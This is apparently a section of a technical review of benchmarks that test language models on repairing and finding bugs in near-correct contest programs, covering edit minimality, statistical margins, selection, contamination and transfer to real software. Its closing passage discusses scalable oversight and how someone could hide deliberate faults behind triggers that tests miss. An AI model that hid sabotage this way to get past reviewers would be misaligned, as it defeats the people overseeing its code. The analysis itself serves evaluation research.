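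PDB's bugs are planted, so the smallest fix is known, but they aren't mistakes a programmer actually made. In *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) used real mistakes and compared each model's repair with the programmer's own. They matched faulty programs with the same person's later accepted versions, using about 3,000 submissions from 2015 to 2025 that seven Codeforces users gave them.

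They measured how much of a program survives a fix by counting lines. If a fix leaves $c$ lines unchanged, deletes $d$ and adds $a$, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c}{c+d+a}.$$

The largest-sum program has seven lines. The person's fix replaces one line, so it keeps six, deletes one and adds one, for a similarity of 6/8, or 75%. A model that also rewrites two other lines keeps four, deletes three and adds three, for a similarity of 4/10, or 40%. Dividing the model's similarity by the person's gives a ratio of 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the model preserved less of the program than the person did.

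Stoica and colleagues kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 60%, on the grounds that anything lower was probably a reimplementation. This left 567 pairs, of which they used 356 for the final comparison. GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three OpenAI models they tested, had these results:

| Similarity of the person's fix | Programs | Ratio when asked to fix | Solved by fixing | Solved from scratch |
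|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 60 | 1.02 | 83% | 97% |
| 70–80% | 66 | 0.94 | 91% | 97% |
| 80–90% | 115 | 0.87 | 86% | 98% |
| 90–100% | 115 | 0.83 | 95% | 93% |

When asked for a fix, GPT-5.1 usually edited the faulty program instead of starting again. Solutions it wrote from scratch had ratios of only 0.10 to 0.15, because they shared little with the faulty program beyond standard opening lines. But when the person's fix was smaller, the model changed more code that the person had left alone.

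It also solved more problems from scratch than by fixing, except where the person had changed very little. In that group, fixing was ahead by 2 points, or about two programs. The two smaller models never did better by fixing.

Training data may account for part of this gap. Many of the problems are old, and GPT-5.1 may have seen solutions to them, which would help it more with writing a new program than with repairing someone else's. Xu and colleagues found signs of this in UOJ-Bench. Models were worse at writing solutions to newer hard problems than to older ones, but their repair scores were about the same for both.

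### Whether a correct rewrite is good enough

A user who wants a working program may not care whether the model repaired the old one, and rewriting is often the better way to get one. Over all 356 programs, GPT-5.1 solved about 96% by writing from scratch and 89% by fixing. When Stoica and colleagues used an optimised prompt that pushed the model harder towards small changes, it solved only 84%. People also rewrite their programs. The 60% threshold removed about 900 submissions, more than the study kept.

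This reply works best for contest problems, where the statement specifies everything the program must do and the judge can check a new program as easily as an edited one. In a larger project, the existing code may handle cases that nobody documented, and a reviewer has to read every changed line. Stoica and colleagues add that a student learns little about a mistake from a program that replaces their own.

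Extra edits can also break working code. PDB inspected repairs that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one.

When models are allowed to rewrite the program, a repair score is a fair measure of whether they can turn a wrong program into one that passes, but poor evidence that they found the bug. VIBEPASS does not limit edits or measure unnecessary changes, so its repair score cannot distinguish a model that found the bug from one that rewrote the program without finding it.

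### Feedback and further attempts

All the UOJ-Bench repair scores above are for a single attempt. With up to 100 independent attempts per program, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 41 of 50 randomly chosen programs with covert errors. It received no feedback between attempts, so this result shows only that it could usually produce at least one correct repair within 100 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B feedback after each failed repair, for up to ten turns. It did much better than it did with ten independent attempts, although similar feedback had made almost no difference when the model was trying to break programs.

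Feedback on a failed repair is probably more useful because it can include the judge's failing input, the program's output and the expected answer. For the largest-sum program, the input might be [−3, −1, −2], with an output of 0 and an expected answer of −1, which strongly suggests that the starting value is wrong. The judge's failing input is also a better test than the ones in VIBEPASS, nearly half of which were faulty or didn't expose a bug.

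A model can produce similar feedback itself by writing a simple, slow solution and searching for inputs on which its output differs from the faulty program's. In *DEPRO*, Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026) used this method with ChatGPT-5 on 13 faulty Codeforces submissions. The model repaired all 13 and needed 64% fewer attempts than it did without the failing tests. This evidence is weak because they chose submissions that had taken the model four attempts on average, so it would probably have needed fewer if it had simply tried again without the tests.

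Models often have to work with tests whose expected outputs may be wrong. UTDebug, a repair method by Prasad and colleagues, has two safeguards against such tests:

1. The model proposes several test inputs and predicts the output for each one eight times. The method keeps the most common answer and discards the test if no answer has a majority.
2. The model edits the program in response to one failing test. The method then runs the new version on all the generated tests, usually three, and undoes the edit unless the pass rate has risen.

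Suppose the generated tests for the largest-sum program are [4, −1, 2] with an expected output of 5, [5] with an expected output of 5, and [−3, −1, −2] with an incorrect expected output of −6. The faulty program passes the first two. If the model changes it to return the sum of the whole list, it passes all three, so UTDebug accepts the edit even though the new program is much worse. Adding a fourth test, [2, −5, 4] with an expected output of 4, would prevent this. The original program passes it and the new one fails it, so the pass rate would stay at three out of four and UTDebug would undo the edit.

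The example suggests that correct outputs matter more than undoing edits, and Prasad and colleagues' results support this. On MBPP+Fix, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired 23.1% of the programs without tests and 37.5% with the full method, using tests from a version of the model trained to write them. The score fell to 34.4% without the undo step and to 26.2% without the vote on outputs, the latter a loss of nearly four-fifths of the gain from tests.

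## How far the scores can be generalised

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote full tests for 79.8% of the 173 programs in VIBEPASS when it was told that the programs were wrong. That figure comes from one run on one set of programs. People usually want to draw broader conclusions from it, such as how well the model would do on other near-correct programs or on the code in their own projects.

### Sampling error

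Suppose first that the 173 bugs were an independent random sample of similar bugs. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ bugs is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.798 \times 0.202}{173}} \approx 0.031.$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 6 points either way.

The bugs come from only 76 problems, and a model that misunderstands a problem may miss every bug in the attempts at it. Statisticians allow for this with the "design effect", $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. The effect can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths questions in different ways. A model's score had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when each set had one question from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants of each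 of ten templates.

VIBEPASS has an average of 2.28 bugs per problem. If the correlation is 0.5, the margin becomes

$$6.0 \times \sqrt{1 + 1.28 \times 0.5} \approx 7.7 \text{ points},$$

which is what about 106 unrelated bugs would give.

The 0.5 is an assumption. Qiu measured a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of one maths question, but only about 0.03 between SWE-bench tasks from the same software project. The correlation between bugs in attempts at the same problem is probably in between. UOJ-Bench suggests a rough lower bound of about 0.08. Its four difficulty levels account for about 8% of the variation in whether Gemini 3 Pro broke a program with a covert error, and programs for the same problem share a level.

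| Assumed correlation | 95% margin for a score of 79.8% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points |
| 0.08 | 6.3 points |
| 0.5 | 7.7 points |
| 0.74 | 8.3 points |

These margins are calculated as if every problem had the same number of bugs. VIBEPASS allows up to four per problem, and with the most uneven split possible, the margin at a correlation of 0.5 would rise to 8.7 points.

A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. UOJ-Bench's covert hacking set has 1,046 programs, which would give Gemini 3 Pro's score a margin of error of 3 points if the results were independent. But the set allows up to ten programs per problem. If every problem had ten, a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same problem would widen the margin to 7 points. REFUTE avoids this by using one program per problem.

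Bansal and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, but this probably matters less than the small number of problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 models attempted 99 recent LeetCode problems five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

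Repeated attempts could help more in VIBEPASS, because Bansal and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which makes a model's answers vary more than the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used where they could. Bug finding may also be less consistent than problem solving, since Gemini 3 Pro eventually broke 93 of 100 UOJ programs even though fewer than half of its single attempts succeeded.

Small differences between models are even less certain than the scores. In VIBEPASS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote full tests for 70.5% of the programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 68.8%, a difference of three programs. In the LeetCode study, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

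A paired analysis can separate more of them. It compares two models program by program, so that programs which are hard for both don't add to the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this because the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the last term is large when two models succeed on the same items.

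Opus 4.6 scored 9.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.6. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 9 points on that difference. If the models had different results on 20% of the programs, a paired analysis would reduce the margin to 6.5 points, or to 8.3 points after the same correction for shared problems. Opus's lead over Sonnet is therefore probably real, and its 54-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is certainly real.

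The correction can be much larger when a lead comes from a few groups of items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied it to neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. The median design effect was 1.88, but one pair's was 31.5 because the gap came mostly from particular subjects.

### Selection by models

A margin of error also assumes random sampling, but these programs were not chosen at random. For VIBEPASS, Bansal and colleagues dropped problems that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve.

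Keeping only the problems that one model failed can distort a ranking. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 600 of 1,000 problems, and a builder keeps only the 400 that A failed. If the two models fail for unrelated reasons, B will solve about 240 of these, while A may solve none. If B has exactly the same weaknesses as A, it will solve none either. The filter generally lowers scores, most of all for the model used to filter and others like it.

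The 12 models that Bansal and colleagues tested include none of the three used for filtering, but they do include newer models from the same companies, which may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. The filter used one model from each of the three companies, which should spread the disadvantage among them. It used no NVIDIA model, which should if anything have helped NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but that model was still one of the two weakest at writing full tests.

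REFUTE did test the model used to filter its programs. Sinha and colleagues removed 58 programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's random tests could break. The same model then broke three of the remaining 324 programs (0.9%), the lowest score of the five models. The filter may have contributed to this result, but other models could probably have broken many of the 58 programs too. The next-lowest model, DeepSeek-V3, broke only about five more programs than Gemini.

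Five of the models tested on VIBEPASS, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, also wrote candidate bugs for it. Each bug a model contributed comes from a problem that model had failed at least once, so including these problems could lower its score. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 contributed no bugs, although earlier Claude models did.

The effect doesn't look large. Gemini 3 Pro solved 81.6% of the problems from scratch and Gemini 3 Flash 78.9%, more than either Claude model. Gu and colleagues also found no sign that models have particular trouble with their own mistakes, though they tested much older models. The effect could still account for a gap of a few points between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Leaving out the bugs that either model wrote would make the comparison fairer.

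Selection can raise scores as well. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the pairs of faulty and corrected programs for UOJ-Bench's repair sets and to discard any pair in which both versions were wrong. Their prompt told GPT-5 to label both versions wrong whenever it was unsure or didn't understand the algorithm. The check could therefore have removed the bugs that were hardest for GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested. People reviewed every pair with this label for the covert set and found no errors, but the paper doesn't mention a similar review for the overt set.

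The filters also affect comparisons between solving problems and finding bugs. REFUTE's filter mainly made bug finding harder, while VIBEPASS's filter lowers solving scores directly and bug-finding scores only indirectly. This may help explain why the two abilities look about equal in VIBEPASS but far apart in REFUTE. It also means neither result can be applied to unselected code.

Comparisons of one model on the same programs under two conditions are much safer to generalise. On average, the share of VIBEPASS programs for which models wrote full tests was 11 percentage points lower when they had to decide for themselves whether each program was wrong. Both scores come from the same selected programs, so selection can't have created the gap by itself, although the gap might be smaller for easier bugs. Very large differences between models, such as Opus's lead over Flash-Lite, should generalise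 too.

### Contamination

A model may also do well because its training data included the problems or their solutions, which is known as contamination. Such a model should do worse on items too recent to be in that data.

Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in the results of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. They kept only items classified as Hard, so that changes in difficulty would not distort the trend, and calculated a success rate for each year. The models wrote fewer correct solutions to newer problems, but their hacking and repair scores stayed roughly stable. The researchers conclude that success at solving older problems comes partly from memory, whereas hacking and repair depend more on reasoning.

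This is plausible, because the answers to debugging tasks are harder to memorise. To recall a repair, a model would need to have trained on the faulty program paired with its correction, and someone would first have to match the two in a user's submission history. VIBEPASS is also partly protected because models wrote its faulty programs recently, but later models may train on the published benchmark.

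The stable trend is weaker evidence than it seems because there are few Hard problems for each year. Judging from the published success rates, only 71 of the 216 programs in the covert repair set belong to problems at the Hard level. Over ten years, that would average about seven programs a year, too few to measure a yearly score with a margin of error below 35 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B repaired only five of the 71, so its score had almost no room to fall. The hacking set has 378 programs at this level, but even 38 a year would leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro.

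Another difficulty is that the dates for hacking and repair seem to be when users submitted the programs. A new submission to an old problem would then count as recent, even if the model had seen dozens of solutions to that problem.

It's also unclear how secret the answers are. Xu and colleagues argue that models can't have memorised the inputs used in hacks because UOJ doesn't release its test data. But they also say that the site's hack submissions are open to the community, which let them collect faulty programs together with the inputs that broke them. A web crawler might have been able to collect them too.

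### From contest problems to software

Scores can change a great deal even between two near-correct benchmarks. The next table compares repair without a test in VIBEPASS with repair of covert errors in UOJ-Bench:

| Model | VIBEPASS | UOJ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.5% | 9.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B is 24 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on one benchmark and 38 points behind on the other. The UOJ programs are mostly human-written C++, often for olympiad-level problems, and a patch can change at most 10% of the program. VIBEPASS uses model-written Python and has no such limit.

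Code in a real project differs from both by much more. In a contest, the model receives one short program and a full specification, and correctness can be tested exactly. Somebody reviewing the largest-sum program can check the problem statement to see whether the list may be all negative and whether an empty run is allowed. In a project, the function may be one of thousands, and perhaps nobody has written down what it should return for an all-negative list.

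A near-correct benchmark gives the model the right file from the start. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what this contest format leaves out. It examined the ten leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects. All ten failed on 30 bugs whose fixes the models had probably seen in training, and for 16 of these the main problem was finding the right place in the code. All ten also failed on 25 bugs whose fixes the models had probably not seen, and 15 of these required changes to several files. Of the 61 probably unseen bugs that all ten fixed, 49 needed changes to only one file.

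A natural check would be to see whether models that do well on near-correct programs also do well on SWE-bench Verified. However, those scores have a contamination problem of their own. Wu and colleagues developed BenchChecker to estimate how much it matters. The method has two stages:

1. It tests whether the model trained on a project. The researchers find code that recurs within the project and contains a word that is rare elsewhere, give the model the part before that word, and count how often it supplies the exact word.
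2. It tests whether the official fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If so, the training data probably included the fix.

For three open models with known training data, the method separated contaminated bugs from clean ones well, with a score (AUC) of about 0.9 on most of the benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then recalculated the SWE-bench Verified results using only the bugs that appeared clean. The leading submission, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model, changed as follows:

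| Estimated time for a person to fix | All bugs | Clean bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

The ten submissions' overall scores fell by between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original values. On bugs that take one to four hours to fix, the scores fell by between 20% and 29%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory for harder bugs.

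Part of the overall fall occurs because the clean set has a larger share of hard bugs. Bugs that take one to four hours to fix make up 14% of the clean set but only 8% of the original. If the clean set had the original mix of difficulty, the Doubao-Seed score would be 77.6%, a fall of only 1.6%. The same adjustment reduces the largest fall from 11.8% to 7.5%.

The results for the harder bugs rest on only 21 to 25 clean tasks. All ten submissions did worse on these, but their results are not independent, because they attempted nearly the same tasks and seven used Claude 4 models. The clean bugs may also be harder for other reasons. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so a fix that was missing at a later cutoff had usually been removed or rewritten. Code that changes this way may be difficult to repair.

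GPT-4's score fell by 42.5% on the clean bugs, while those of the 2025 models fell by 5.2% to 14.7%. Weaker models would probably lose a larger share of their scores if the clean bugs were simply harder, so greater difficulty could explain the pattern. Wu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that newer models generalise better. Under either explanation, contamination doesn't seem to account for most of what recent models achieve on SWE-bench Verified, but it makes small differences there a poor standard for judging other benchmarks.

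An August 2026 study addressed transfer more directly. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, took seven models that other groups had trained to fix software issues and compared each with the model it was built from. They used three tasks based on Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing function, completing half of one, and repairing a corrupted one. They also used recent LiveCodeBench problems. Three of the models had these results before and after the training:

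| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Django repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | 7.0% → 37.2% | 47.4% → 13.9% | 28.2% → 25.8% |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 7.0% → 34.4% | 47.4% → 40.7% | 28.2% → 29.6% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 23.0% → 42.2% | 46.8% → 51.3% | 61.0% → 60.1% |

All seven models improved by at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but they did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons on other tasks and better in ten. Shibaev and colleagues also trained models on one Django task at a time. Each model improved on the task it had practised, but scores on the others fell in 13 comparisons and rose in five.

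Some of these losses are weak evidence of the models' ability to program. OpenHands LM 32B, for example, sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The study used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test was run once, so the small changes may be noise. The researchers also found that much stronger models usually do better on most coding tasks.

Whether a high score carries over to real projects depends partly on what produced it. The large gap between Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite in VIBEPASS probably reflects a general difference in ability, some of which should carry over. A gain from training on near-correct programs is less likely to. Deng and colleagues' Arbiter became much better at breaking contest programs after training on them, but that alone is no reason to expect it to review a web application better.

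Bansal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 across models between scores for writing full tests and scores for repairing programs. But both scores come from the same contest problems, so the correlation can't show whether either skill is useful elsewhere. A more informative study would have the same models debug near-correct programs and review real software changes, then check whether models that did better on one also did better on the other.

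### Honest and deliberate faults

Sinha and colleagues connect finding counterexamples with "scalable oversight", in which models help people to supervise other models. They argue that a model that is good at finding mistakes could be a better judge of another model's reasoning. But the bugs in these benchmarks are almost all honest mistakes, or imitations of them, and REFUTE excludes the submissions that contestants had sabotaged to bait hackers. Someone hiding a fault can study the tests, choose a trigger that they miss and make the faulty code look like a sensible optimisation. Such a fault could be much harder to find than an honest mistake, or easier if the disguise is clumsy, like the odd constants in the bait submissions. A high score on near-correct code therefore doesn't measure how well a model would detect intentional concealment.
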